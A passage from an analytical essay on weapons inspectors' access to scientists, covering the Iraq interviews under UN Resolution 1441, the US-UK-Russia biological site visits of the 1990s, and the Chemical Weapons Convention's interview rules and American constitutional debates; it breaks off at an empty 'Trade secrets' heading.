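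The United States and Britain sponsored the resolution, and they or another Council member probably proposed the interviews abroad, because Blix and ElBaradei's letter a month earlier had mentioned only people in Iraq. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) summarises the members' statements after the vote. Most members discussed whether the text authorised an attack. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, called it fundamentally important that the resolution reaffirmed respect for Iraq's sovereignty, and Syria's representative made a similar point. The summary records no objection to the interview clauses. China also voted in favour, so the United States and China have both supported the most intrusive grades of access for a third country.

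The Security Council did not order Iraq to allow private interviews with its specialists until 2002, eleven years after Iraq lost the war, so defeat alone does not explain the order. By 2002, inspectors had spent seven years examining sites and documents without resolving every question, and the United States was again ready to use force. Iraq could not have resisted such an order in 1991 either, but the Council had not yet concluded that it needed one.

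The text also did not say what would happen if a scientist refused to come alone. Iraq was obliged to provide access, but it could insist that it was not stopping anyone.

### The lists of names

Blix began with the right to obtain names, asking Iraq for a list on 12 December 2002. Before the end of the month, UN News' *Iraq gives UN list of scientists involved in producing weapons* (2002) reported that Iraq had supplied more than 500 names across the four kinds of weapon.

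UNMOVIC was not satisfied with the names Iraq provided. Blix told the Council on 27 January that Iraq had named about 400 people in UNMOVIC's three areas of responsibility, and had since added some 80. He compared this with the 3,500 people UNSCOM had known about, according to *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*, the UN's own summary, reprinted by Scoop. On those figures, Iraq had named about one in seven. The first list even left out people Iraq had named in an earlier declaration, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003).

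The IAEA did better than UNMOVIC. It obtained an updated list of 430 key technical staff from the old nuclear programme, with their current places of work, and judged that this covered the great majority of the essential people. A list of key staff is much easier to complete than the list UNMOVIC had requested, of everyone ever associated with a programme.

In February 2003 Iraq began to name people who it said had destroyed chemical and biological weapons and missiles in the summer of 1991. These people mattered because Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret and said it had few documents to prove it. By the time the inspectors left in March, UNMOVIC had received 31 lists, five of which named experts who had handled or destroyed banned material, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

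UNMOVIC could tell that the December list of 500 names was poor only because it had inherited UNSCOM's files. Inspectors who arrive in a country for the first time have no such files and might well accept a similar list as adequate.

### Private interviews in Baghdad

The inspectors talked to Iraqis at nearly every site they visited. ElBaradei told the Council that the IAEA had interviewed a great many scientists, managers and technicians, mostly at their workplaces during unannounced inspections, which had helped it check Iraq's declarations. At first, however, the Iraqis would not talk to the inspectors in private.

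In January 2003 an IAEA team flew by helicopter to a former nuclear site to interview a man in private, as inspectors had a right to do. UN News' *Iraqi personnel decline UN request for private interviews* reported that he declined, so the team interviewed him in the presence of an official from Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, the office that dealt with inspectors. UNMOVIC, by contrast, cancelled interviews when the interviewee insisted on a witness. When one man arrived at a Baghdad hotel on 27 January with an Iraqi official, UNMOVIC did not interview him.

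By the next day, no private interviews had taken place. UNMOVIC had asked 13 people, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*, or 16, according to the inspectors' press statement on the IAEA website (2003). A week earlier, Iraq's government had promised Blix and ElBaradei that it would "encourage" people to accept. That word fits the gap in Resolution 1441, since a government can encourage people to accept and still let them refuse.

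The refusals do not look like free choices, however. Shortly before Blix returned to Baghdad for more talks in February, Iraq told UNMOVIC that three people who had declined had changed their minds. Most of the other acceptances came in early March, when an invasion looked close. Blix gave the figures to the Council on 7 March, in a statement that the website Al-Bab reproduces. He said that Iraq now seemed to be encouraging interviewees not to ask for an official or a tape recorder. UNMOVIC's running totals were as follows.

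| Date in 2003 | People asked for a private interview | People who accepted or gave one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 | Scoop |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 | UNMOVIC |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 | Al-Bab |
| 18 March | 54 | 14 | Arms Control Today |

Seven of the first ten people who agreed to be interviewed did so in a single week. After that, UNMOVIC asked 16 more people but held only four more interviews, although some of the 16 might have agreed if the inspectors had stayed longer. Those who agreed talked at length. On one day, UNMOVIC questioned a senior scientist for about four hours and a missile expert for two and a half, both without an Iraqi witness, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward*.

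The IAEA interviewed 17 people it had selected, at places it had chosen. The Iraq Inquiry quotes the agency's account of how the conditions changed. At first, interviewees refused to meet inspectors without an Iraqi observer. Later ones agreed to come alone but asked for a tape recording. In the end, two spoke in private without a recording.

A taped interview falls somewhere between an escorted and a private one. Elena, the imaginary chip engineer, could use a recording to prove that she had kept her country's secrets, but only if she could show it to her government. She would then have to speak as carefully as if an official were sitting next to her. The Iraqis who asked for a tape presumably understood this.

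The IAEA found that most of the 17 interviews helped it significantly to understand Iraq's nuclear capabilities, although only two were fully private by the standard of Resolution 1441. The inspectors already knew a lot about the nuclear programme and could check technical answers against samples, contracts and equipment, so an interview could be useful without being private.

Iraq's complaints now went beyond sovereignty. Blix told the Council on 27 January that Iraq had publicly accused the inspectors of asking questions of an intelligence character, an accusation he rejected as far-fetched. The IAEA wanted to know whether some aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy were for rockets, as Iraq said, or for centrifuges, so it had to ask Iraqis about rockets that the Council had not banned. The United States was preparing to attack, and someone who built conventional rockets might still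 have worried that such questions were meant to gather intelligence.

Interviewees could also attract unwelcome attention. After speaking to a metallurgist about the tubes, the IAEA published a statement that named him and said he had not worked on Iraq's past nuclear programme. It added that the inspectors had not concluded that Iraq had a secret programme. The inspectors meant to correct a misunderstanding, but within a day of his confidential meeting with them, the man was in the international news.

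### Interviews abroad

No interviews abroad appear to have taken place under Resolution 1441. At the end of February UNMOVIC was still studying how to conduct them. On 7 March Blix said he intended to request such interviews shortly, and the IAEA settled the arrangements before its inspectors left. Neither body reported holding one. The UN withdrew its staff on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day.

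Blix thought that interviews abroad might help, because interviewees were hard to protect from pressure inside Iraq. The former inspector in the PNNL recordings disagreed, worrying about relatives left behind. The resolution's offer to help family members travel could only partly solve this problem. An engineer might bring a spouse and children, but probably not parents, siblings and their families. The more relatives came, the more the journey would look like a defection, and the harder it would be for the engineer to go home.

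In August 1995 Hussein Kamal, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan with his family and spoke to UNSCOM and the IAEA there. He told them that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. UNMOVIC later listed the notes of the meeting among the main documents behind its mandate. The meeting was the closest thing to an interview abroad in the Iraqi record, although Kamal had left Iraq on his own initiative. In February 1996 he went back after a promise of pardon and was dead within days. Any scientist whom UNMOVIC invited to Cyprus seven years later would have known what happened to him.

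### What coercion secured

Coercion was much more effective at getting inspectors access to places and objects than to people. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and Iraq nearly always let the inspectors in promptly. On 21 February Blix ordered Iraq to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which could fly further than 150 kilometres. By the time the inspectors left, Iraq had destroyed 72 of them under UN supervision. In the same period UNMOVIC obtained 14 private interviews.

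A government under pressure can destroy missiles while inspectors watch and make its scientists available for interviews, but it cannot make the inspectors believe what the scientists say. Blix told the Council in June 2003 that Iraq's totalitarian regime had cast a shadow on the credibility of all the interviews, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). The pressure may even have made the interviews less credible, because Iraq's scientists knew that a wrong word could help start a war, so honest and dishonest scientists would probably have said much the same thing.

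A rough calculation shows how little such testimony can prove. Suppose that a scientist who knew of hidden anthrax would deny it nine times out of ten, while one who knew that there was none would always deny it. Each denial then multiplies the odds that the anthrax exists by 0.9, so 14 denials reduce the odds to about 23 per cent of their starting value. A government that began by thinking hidden anthrax four times as likely as not would end up undecided. Even this overstates the evidence, because it treats the witnesses as independent, and the same government could have instructed all of them. If interviewees who felt safe abroad would lie only half the time, three of their denials would count for more than those 14. A confession would have been stronger evidence, since a scientist under Saddam Hussein had strong reasons not to make a false one. Interviews in Iraq could therefore have exposed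 a hidden programme, but they were badly suited to showing that there was none.

UNMOVIC needed that kind of proof. Iraq said that it had destroyed its anthrax in 1991, and the inspectors had to decide whether to believe it. They had time to question only a handful of the people who had supposedly done the work before UNMOVIC left Iraq. According to its report of May 2003, neither the inspections nor Iraq's explanations had shortened the list of unresolved questions. After the war, Blix warned that it was wrong to assume that something existed just because it was unaccounted for.

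More interviews might not have prevented the war. ElBaradei told the Council in January 2003 that the IAEA had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and expected to give credible assurance within a few months that none existed. The United States invaded before then. As Ifft's distinction between monitoring and verification implies, the inspectors could supply evidence, but governments judged compliance. According to the Iraq Inquiry, when the war began neither Blix nor ElBaradei had told the Council that Iraq was failing to comply or that they could not finish their work.

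The invasion gave the occupying powers the access to scientists that Resolution 1441 had required. Like the Allies in Germany after 1945, they could question them without officials of the defeated government present, and Blix expected that witnesses would no longer be afraid to say what they knew. The American-led Iraq Survey Group interviewed many of them. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and, as scientists had said, had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the war began.

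## The American, British and Russian agreement on biological sites, 1990 to 2001

The Soviet Union, unlike Iraq, could veto any Security Council order aimed at itself, so when the United States and Britain wanted to question Soviet weapons scientists in 1990, they had to ask for permission. In 1992 Russia promised them probably the nearest thing to a strong right of interview that great powers have ever agreed among themselves.

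All three countries belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons but provides for no inspectors. Western governments had suspected since 1979, when anthrax escaped from a weapons factory at Sverdlovsk, that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a large secret programme.

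David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who later went on all the visits in both directions, describes these events in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*. Britain and the United States already had impressive intelligence, but only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to get their leaders' attention. President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He denied that there was a programme, but in 1990 he invited American and British experts to visit laboratories of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation for which Pasechnik had worked.

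The two sides then spent months negotiating the length of the visits, the size of the team and its vaccinations, which gave the Soviet hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The team visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts closed off the plague laboratories, supposedly because of quarantine rules. In Leningrad they said that some enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

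The most serious incident took place at Koltsovo, in Siberia. Technical staff admitted to the visitors that they were doing research on smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted them, but the officials could not properly explain why the institute had the virus. This was in effect an escorted interview, and it was useful because the hosts had failed to agree on a story. The visitors could hardly count on that happening again, since the government could brief its staff better before the next visit.

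By the time the team arrived, the Soviet government had made clear that it expected return visits. In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites, including three military sites that had contributed to the weapons programme the United States gave up in 1969. Its members saw derelict filling lines and storage bunkers, and claimed that the Americans were preserving their capability for possible future use.

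### The joint statement of September 1992

The Soviet Union dissolved that month. Boris Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, banned the illegal work by decree in April 1992, but new information from a defector suggested that some of it continued. In August the American and British governments protested. Senior officials of the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September and issued a joint statement. The US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) reproduces it.

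Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The visits would include "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping", subject to protection for commercial secrets. START, signed a year earlier, gave American inspectors no right to interview Russian missile engineers.

Russia would open its civilian sites first, and "comparable visits" to American and British civilian sites would follow on the same basis. A working group would consider visits to military sites, with the same four elements, "on a reciprocal basis". The three governments had therefore promised visits only to the civilian laboratories, which mattered less than the military ones. Kelly places Biopreparat at the edge of the Soviet programme, where it supplied expertise and a respectable front for the military.

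An American official told reporters that the United States would accept Russian visits only if its own first visits to Russia had "a positive outcome", according to Dybvik's *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (1992). The joint statement contains no such condition.

The statement's three words on interviews did not settle who would choose the interviewees, whether an official could sit in, or whether a scientist could decline. The statement also did not require a personnel declaration. In it, Russia reported that it had halved the number of people in its military biological programmes, but gave neither names nor totals. Without them, nobody could check the reduction or find out where the people who had left had gone.

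The first test came in November 1992, when a commission of senior Russian academics, appointed on Yeltsin's orders, investigated Pasechnik's old institute. The Americans and British came as observers, but in practice they asked the questions while the commission watched. After four days the commission concluded that nothing improper was going on. The observers could ask whatever they liked and still found the inquiry superficial, which suggests that the right to ask questions achieves little when the people answering have no reason to be frank.

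### What the 1993 rules said about staff

By May 1993 the three governments had agreed on detailed rules for visits. The host had to arrange a briefing on the site's current work and make sure staff were present and authorised to discuss past activity.

The second requirement, authorisation, is needed because someone who has worked on a secret programme usually commits a crime by describing it to foreigners. If Elena, the imaginary chip engineer, has signed a secrecy agreement, inspectors will learn from her only that she is not allowed to answer. Authorisation removes that excuse and protects her from prosecution afterwards. But it also lets her government decide who receives permission and for which subjects, so the rule fits an escorted interview much better than a private one.

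The same rules limited sampling and recording, and introduced managed access. Within eight months of the joint statement, three of its four elements were subject to restrictions, while the clause on staff had become more precise. The negotiators may have found access to staff easier to concede than sampling, because a host can prepare a scientist for an interview but has much less control over what a laboratory in Maryland will find in a sample.

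### The visits of 1993 and 1994

A British minister gave Parliament the dates of the visits (Hansard, 1999) but refused to name the sites, citing commercial confidentiality. Kelly named them three years later.

| Dates | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 16 October 1993 | American and British | Institute of Veterinary Virology, Pokrov; chemical plant, Berdsk |
| 10 to 21 January 1994 | American and British | Chemical plant, Omutninsk; Institute of Microbiology, Obolensk (second visit) |
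| 15 February to 2 March 1994 | Russian | Pfizer, Vigo, Indiana; Pfizer, Groton, Connecticut; Plum Island Animal Disease Center, New York |
| 22 to 25 March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the visitors found large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for filling weapons, all built after the convention came into force in 1975. They could not investigate much further. Each side had only four visits, and Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that also worried the visitors. The Russians defined a site by its legal boundaries, and offered to open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up a visit to another site on their list.

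The Russians chose Pfizer's plant at Vigo because the United States had equipped the site at the end of the Second World War to grow anthrax and fill bombs with it. What remained was dilapidated and clearly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets at Vigo and Groton that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. The American government could order the staff of an army laboratory to receive foreign inspectors, but it had to persuade a private company, which American constitutional law protects from many searches.

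Kelly, who was there, thought the visits uncomfortable but unlikely to have cost Pfizer anything. They still shocked the American drug industry. The British visit went much more smoothly. The Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax, when in fact it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. Advised by the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, the company gave the Russians the access they asked for and showed that it had never done anything the convention prohibits. The two bad visits in the United States and the good one in Liverpool are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that a company's reaction depends partly on how well its government prepares it.

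### How the process ended

After visiting each other's civilian sites, the three governments turned to the military ones. They met in London in April 1994 and in Moscow that autumn to discuss "Rules of the Road" for future visits. The rules limited visits to two days, kept visitors away from parts of a location that fell outside the agreed site, and required both sides to agree on the objectives beforehand. According to Kelly, the rules restricted contact between the visitors and the staff. Even if a scientist was present and authorised to talk, the visitors would have little time to find out whom to ask, and could hardly pursue an answer that led beyond the agreed objectives. Nobody tested the rules, because no more visits took place.

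David Franz, an American army colonel and veterinary scientist, described the Moscow talks in an interview on the website of the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011). The diplomats haggled over how many laboratories one side could see for each one it opened, how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up. They sent Franz and a Russian colonel, also a scientist, into another room to settle disputed passages that were "only science". The two men finished in about twenty minutes and were soon talking about their children.

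Franz came to think that the Americans had tried too hard to force the Russians to confess, and should have sent more scientists to talk with them as colleagues. That might have made the visits friendlier, but it is less clear that it would have brought out the truth, because the two colonels had been given the questions on which neither government had much to lose. Franz also recalls that the leaders of the Russian institutes would not admit to having made weapons.

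At the London meeting the Americans and British had given a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. Russia's presentation in return, given in Moscow, fell well short of what they expected. The senior diplomats met once more in October 1995 but only added to the list of disputes. The last step was a letter that the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, sent to the American secretary of state in April 1996. Primakov received no reply. The visitors never entered a Russian military biological site.

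### Kelly's lessons on reciprocity

Kelly blames reciprocity for much of this. The Americans and British wanted something like a challenge inspection, which is one-sided by nature. Gorbachev's original invitation fitted that because he asked for nothing in return. Once the Soviet side demanded return visits, it could make accusations of its own, and attention shifted away from Russia. Kelly calls this the first step in the erosion of American and British confidence in the process.

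Kelly also admits that reciprocity kept the process going. The directors of secret institutes were shocked at having to let foreigners in, and the prospect of inspecting American sites in return probably made it easier for Moscow to win them over. Counting the United States and Britain as one side, the exchange was even, with four sites each in 1991 and four each in 1993 and 1994. But an even exchange gives each side the same number of visits, regardless of how many suspicious sites the other has. Russia, as Kelly points out, had far more sites of legitimate concern, so the Americans and British would sooner or later have needed more visits than they could offer in return.

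Kelly thought tougher negotiation might have avoided the demand for return visits by rebutting unfounded allegations. This seems doubtful, given his own account of why Moscow needed the visits. His view also assumes that both sides can recognise an unfounded allegation. A government will accept a rule that exempts its accuser from visits only if it already trusts that accuser. Kelly was right about the Soviet programme, and the Russian charges about mothballed American factories look like a diversion. But according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), it emerged in 2001 that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects whose legality under the convention was questionable.

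Kelly's other main lesson is that the visitors could judge what their hosts told them only because they had already learned a good deal from defectors, first Pasechnik and later Kantajan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. Alibekov had taken part in the 1991 visits on the Soviet side, and after moving to the United States he confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors. The best information about the programme came from specialists speaking freely abroad, but they had left without their government's permission, and no agreement gave anyone the right to hear them.

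### The protocol the United States rejected in 2001

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have given the treaty its own inspectors. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. Kelly believes that the drug industry's anger about the Russian visits contributed to this decision.

Some evidence supports the connection. In 1998 the industry's main American association warned that inspections could expose companies' secrets and damage their reputations, according to BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*. In 2001 Mahley told the other delegations that the United States thought the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*).

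The timing fits less well with the idea that the Russian visit to Pfizer led the United States to oppose the draft protocol. Zanders and colleagues note that the United States had consistently argued since 1991, before the visit, that nobody could verify compliance with the convention. The risk to commercial secrets was only one of seven main American objections. Others were that a germ weapons laboratory can be small and temporary, that declarations might expose American biodefence work, and that some countries wanted to use the protocol to weaken export controls. Several government departments might have opposed the draft even if the Pfizer visit had gone well.

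By 2001 the draft protocol had little left in it to worry drug companies. Barbara Rosenberg, an American scientist who campaigned for the protocol, writes in *US Policy and the BWC Protocol* that it exempted most pharmaceutical plants from visits. Inspectors would have had to give at least two weeks' notice of any visit and could not have taken samples. According to Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, no country would have received more than seven randomly selected visits a year, and no facility more than three in five years. Inspectors could have investigated a company on suspicion, but only after a majority vote of the new organisation's executive council.

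The Pfizer visits therefore probably did more to weaken the draft than to cause its rejection. The two effects are hard to separate because the weakness then became an argument for rejection. The Arms Control Association reported Mahley as saying that on-site measures had "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" in countries that were likely to cheat. A month earlier, Rosenberg had argued that most of the draft's weaknesses resulted from American requests. She supported the protocol and was not neutral, but American objections had narrowed it for years. If industry pressure helped to produce a draft that Washington could dismiss as useless, Kelly's cautious wording is justified.

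The draft does not seem to have given inspectors a firm right to interview anyone. When experts from the member states first studied possible measures in 1992, India suggested that inspectors could interview any worker at a site. In 2001, Pearson and colleagues reviewed the draft article by article, and their account of the visits and investigations mentions no such right, though an annex containing the detailed rules for investigations may have provided for interviews. During a visit, the host government would have decided the nature and extent of all access to the building and the information in it. During an investigation, it would have had to negotiate with the inspectors and make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying, but it would still have had the final say. In either case, it could have refused a request to speak to a scientist.

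On paper, Russia had promised more in 1992 than the convention's members were willing to promise one another in 2001. The convention still has no inspectors, though its members set up another working group in 2022 whose task included verification. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) was still awaiting the next review conference in 2026, according to CBW Events.

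### Was Russia a peer in 1992?

If Russia signed the joint statement as an equal, great powers can grant one another interviews with weapons scientists, which somewhat weakens the claim that such access has mostly been imposed on weak states. The statement fits the claim fairly well if Russia signed as a weakened state under pressure.

Pressure certainly played a part. Defectors had exposed the programme, Russia's economy was in steep decline, and its government wanted to become what an American official called a "member in good standing" of the community of nations. Dybvik reports that the same official told reporters the Russians understood how their conduct might affect START and the new chemical weapons treaty. The agreement's text reflects this pressure on Russia. It lists eight steps Russia had taken to resolve concerns about its compliance and four more it would take, but no corresponding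 steps by the United States or Britain.

Yet Russia could refuse, and often did. It kept its military sites closed throughout, withheld a full account of the past and did not remove senior directors who had taken part in the illegal work. No war or sanctions followed. Russia's weakness may even have protected it, since Kelly thought the turmoil of those years tended to reduce the pressure London and Washington could apply. They had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed. Kelly also expected Russia to veto any inquiry by the Security Council, which Iraq could not do.

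Russia was therefore a weakened peer of the United States and Britain in 1992. Its weakness helps explain why it agreed to such strong wording, but it was still powerful enough that the visitors gained little from that wording. The case still counts against the broadest version of the claim, because the United States and Britain agreed in writing to open their own civilian laboratories on the same terms, including interviews, and then let the Russians in. But they promised this only for civilian sites, and none of the three governments ever promised the others private interviews.

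## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the American constitutional objections, 1992 to 2014

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a counterexample to the simplest form of the claim about access to specialists, that great powers never let international inspectors question their citizens. It gives inspectors a right to interview staff, and it binds the United States and China on the same terms. Neither country had been defeated or forced to join, and both deposited their ratifications on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect.

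A narrower claim may still be right, depending on what kind of interview the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, and visit ordinary chemical plants because many industrial chemicals are also ingredients of poison gas. Most of these plants in the United States are privately owned, and American lawyers argued for much of the 1990s about whether the Constitution allowed such visits.

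### What inspectors may ask

Under paragraph 46 in Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors may interview "any facility personnel", so they can ask for a particular engineer instead of accepting whoever the company sends. This goes well beyond INF and START, whose inspectors could only put questions through an escort. But the interview takes place "in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party".

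The government's representatives can also object that a question is not relevant, since inspectors may ask only for information they need for the inspection. If the head of the inspection team insists that it is relevant, the engineer still does not have to answer. The team gives the question to the government in writing, and the government replies. On the most awkward subjects, inspectors may therefore get written answers from the government instead of spoken answers from the specialist.

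Under paragraph 46, the only consequence of a refusal is that the inspectors may note it, along with any explanation, in the part of their report on the state's cooperation. In Iraq, by contrast, a refused interview could become part of a case for war.

The right also covers only people who work at the site. It does not cover a chemist who once designed nerve agents and now teaches at a school, and inspectors might never learn the chemist's name, because the convention does not require states to declare personnel. The only people the treaty lists are inspectors, as under INF and START. The OPCW sends every member state the inspectors' names, nationalities and ranks, and a government has 30 days to reject any inspector.

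Inspectors have a different right to interview people after an alleged chemical attack. Part XI of the annex, printed in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, lets them question and examine people who may have been exposed, and question eyewitnesses and the medical staff who treated the victims. Part XI does not require an official to be present, although the general rules let a government send someone to accompany the inspectors. Investigators have since relied heavily on such witnesses in Syria. A nurse or a survivor can help show that someone used a chemical weapon, but seldom knows who made it or how. States may have accepted this questioning more readily because most of the witnesses have no technical secrets to reveal.

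### Interviews in practice

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms, describes a routine inspection. Two to four inspectors usually arrive with three British escorts, one of them a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. At most plants the inspectors may stay for 24 hours, but they may stay for up to 96 hours at plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, which have limited commercial uses and could serve as weapons or their ingredients. After the company briefs them and shows them around, the inspectors compare its production and sales records with what it has declared.

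Much of the talking happens during the tour. The guide advises companies to have knowledgeable people available, such as plant and laboratory managers, and inspectors ask them about their work as necessary. The OPCW's report form has a page for listing interviews, with columns for the interviewee, the interviewers and the type of recording. Elsewhere the form records how many people work at the site, but not who they are.

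In practice, the company can strongly influence whom the inspectors meet. Inspectors are entitled to ask for someone else, but their reports are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often they do. Britain receives about ten inspections a year, and most end without incident. This shows that escorted interviews can be a normal part of doing business, but not that they would expose a cheat, because a company with nothing to hide has every reason to produce its best-informed manager.

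A challenge inspection, which can take place at any site, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice, would be a harder test. According to a UK government guide updated in 2023 or later, no state has yet requested or received one, although several have held practice runs. Inspectors have therefore never used paragraph 46 in a challenge inspection, when staff would have most to hide. Governments may worry that a mistaken accusation would embarrass them or provoke one in return.

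### Searches of private plants

The missile treaties had raised fewer constitutional problems because they mainly concerned government-owned weapons and sites. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, pointed out that nobody thinks the American government has a right to privacy, whereas private companies and individuals do.

Two amendments to the US Constitution mattered most. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a judge's warrant based on probable cause, or good reason to expect evidence of an offence. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves and requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A treaty cannot override either amendment. The government admits the OPCW's inspectors to the country and takes them to the plant, so it has to respect the owner's rights even though the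 inspectors are not American officials.

The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency commissioned a study of the problem while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton 1992), co-written by the lawyers Edward Tanzman and Barry Kellman, proposed different solutions for different sites. Government laboratories had no constitutional rights to protect. The government could require companies to waive their rights in return for contracts or licences for national security work. For other plants that handled the more dangerous chemicals, the study relied on a line of Supreme Court decisions allowing warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries if the law itself limits what inspectors may do. Inspectors would need a warrant only for undeclared sites.

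By 1996 the Clinton administration had settled on a more cautious plan, which Richard Shiffrin of the Justice Department explained to a Senate subcommittee. According to the department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), the government expected most owners to consent to inspections, partly because the chemical industry supported the treaty. If the owner of a declared plant refused, the government would normally ask a judge for an administrative warrant. The government would have to show only that the plant had been chosen under reasonable rules, not that anyone had done wrong.

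A challenge inspection of an undeclared site might require a criminal warrant, and the inspection might not go ahead if the government lacked evidence that someone had probably broken the law. Shiffrin said the United States would still be in full compliance with the treaty, because Part X of the annex lets a government take account of "any constitutional obligations" concerning searches and proprietary rights.

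That was somewhat too reassuring. Part X also requires a government that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way, and it may not use the clause to hide banned activity. The United States could therefore respect a judge's refusal without breaking the treaty, but it would still have to make that effort.

### The critics

Roger Pilon, a constitutional scholar at the Cato Institute, told the same subcommittee that the treaty was neither constitutional nor useful. He drew on an analysis by the law professor John Yoo, who doubted that warrantless searches would meet the Supreme Court's conditions for closely regulated industries. Yoo also argued that only officials ultimately answerable to the American people may exercise federal power, so foreign inspectors could not search American premises under federal law.

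Yoo suggested solving this second problem by having a federal judge issue a warrant before each search. This did not satisfy Pilon, who thought that limiting inspections enough to make them constitutional would leave them too weak to work, especially if other countries claimed similar limits, and that any inspections strong enough to work would deprive Americans of their rights.

Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, similarly concluded that challenge inspections, which mattered most for catching cheats, would be impractical. They expected that the Justice Department would usually be unable to meet the requirements for a warrant.

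Ronald Rotunda, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1998), used the treaty's concessions to privacy as an argument against it. The Supreme Court had recently struck down a drug test for political candidates in Georgia, partly because candidates could choose the date and so easily avoid detection. Rotunda argued that the treaty's searches had a similar defect, because inspectors could examine trucks leaving a suspected site but not private cars, which could also carry large amounts of nerve agent. Stockton and colleagues had recommended exempting private cars because searching them might be unconstitutional. On this reasoning, negotiators who protect privacy in one place may weaken the legal case for searching anywhere else.

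Warrants resolve much of Yoo's objection, since he had proposed them himself. Pilon's dilemma is more serious, but it applies mainly to undeclared private sites. Routine inspections need only consent or an administrative warrant, and the Constitution does not protect government sites, where a state would be likely to hide a weapons programme.

A bigger weakness is that a warrant protects citizens from their government, while a verification treaty is meant to catch governments that cheat. If Washington were secretly making nerve gas with a company's help, the company could refuse consent and the government could give a judge a weak case for a warrant. Both would appear to respect the Constitution. This does not mean the United States would do so, but a suspicious foreign government would have to consider the possibility.

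The lawyers in this debate argued mainly about searches and trade secrets. Neither the Justice Department's testimony nor Pilon's discussed interviews. Perhaps an escorted interview seemed minor compared with letting foreigners into a factory, or nobody had thought much about what would happen if a witness refused to talk.

### Compelled answers

Stockton and colleagues saw no constitutional problem with asking questions, since officials may question anyone who is free to decline. The difficulty begins when the government tries to make someone answer. They recommended giving the office in charge of the treaty the power to issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. If a witness ignored a subpoena, the office could ask a court to enforce it, and anyone who disobeyed the court could be punished for contempt.

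The witness could still invoke the Fifth Amendment if a truthful answer might help convict him. The study proposed use immunity, a promise that prosecutors will not use compelled answers against the person who gave them. A witness who receives it loses the right to stay silent. The proposed immunity would also cover offences unrelated to chemical weapons, because an engineer explaining where a chemical went might have to admit that the plant had dumped it in a river.

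Escorted interviews increase the risk of self-incrimination, because American officials would accompany the inspectors and receive their reports, and so would learn of any crime a witness admitted. A witness interviewed in private would have less to fear from American prosecutors, but the government would have more reason to worry that the witness would reveal secrets.

Stockton and colleagues also found a gap in the draft's rules on secrets. The rules let a government protect confidential "equipment, documentation or areas" but did not mention what people say, so it was unclear whether the United States could forbid an employee to answer a question about classified work. They advised Congress not to let subpoenas cover classified information and noted that, if a case reached an American court, the government could claim a legal privilege for state secrets.

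The draft also did not clearly bar inspectors from taking blood, breath or urine samples from workers to see what they had been handling. The paper recommended that the treaty either ban compulsory sampling or limit it to people who worked close enough to the chemicals for a test to be informative. A nervous worker might find a urine test less unpleasant than long questioning, but American courts treat the test as a search of the person.

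### Trade secrets

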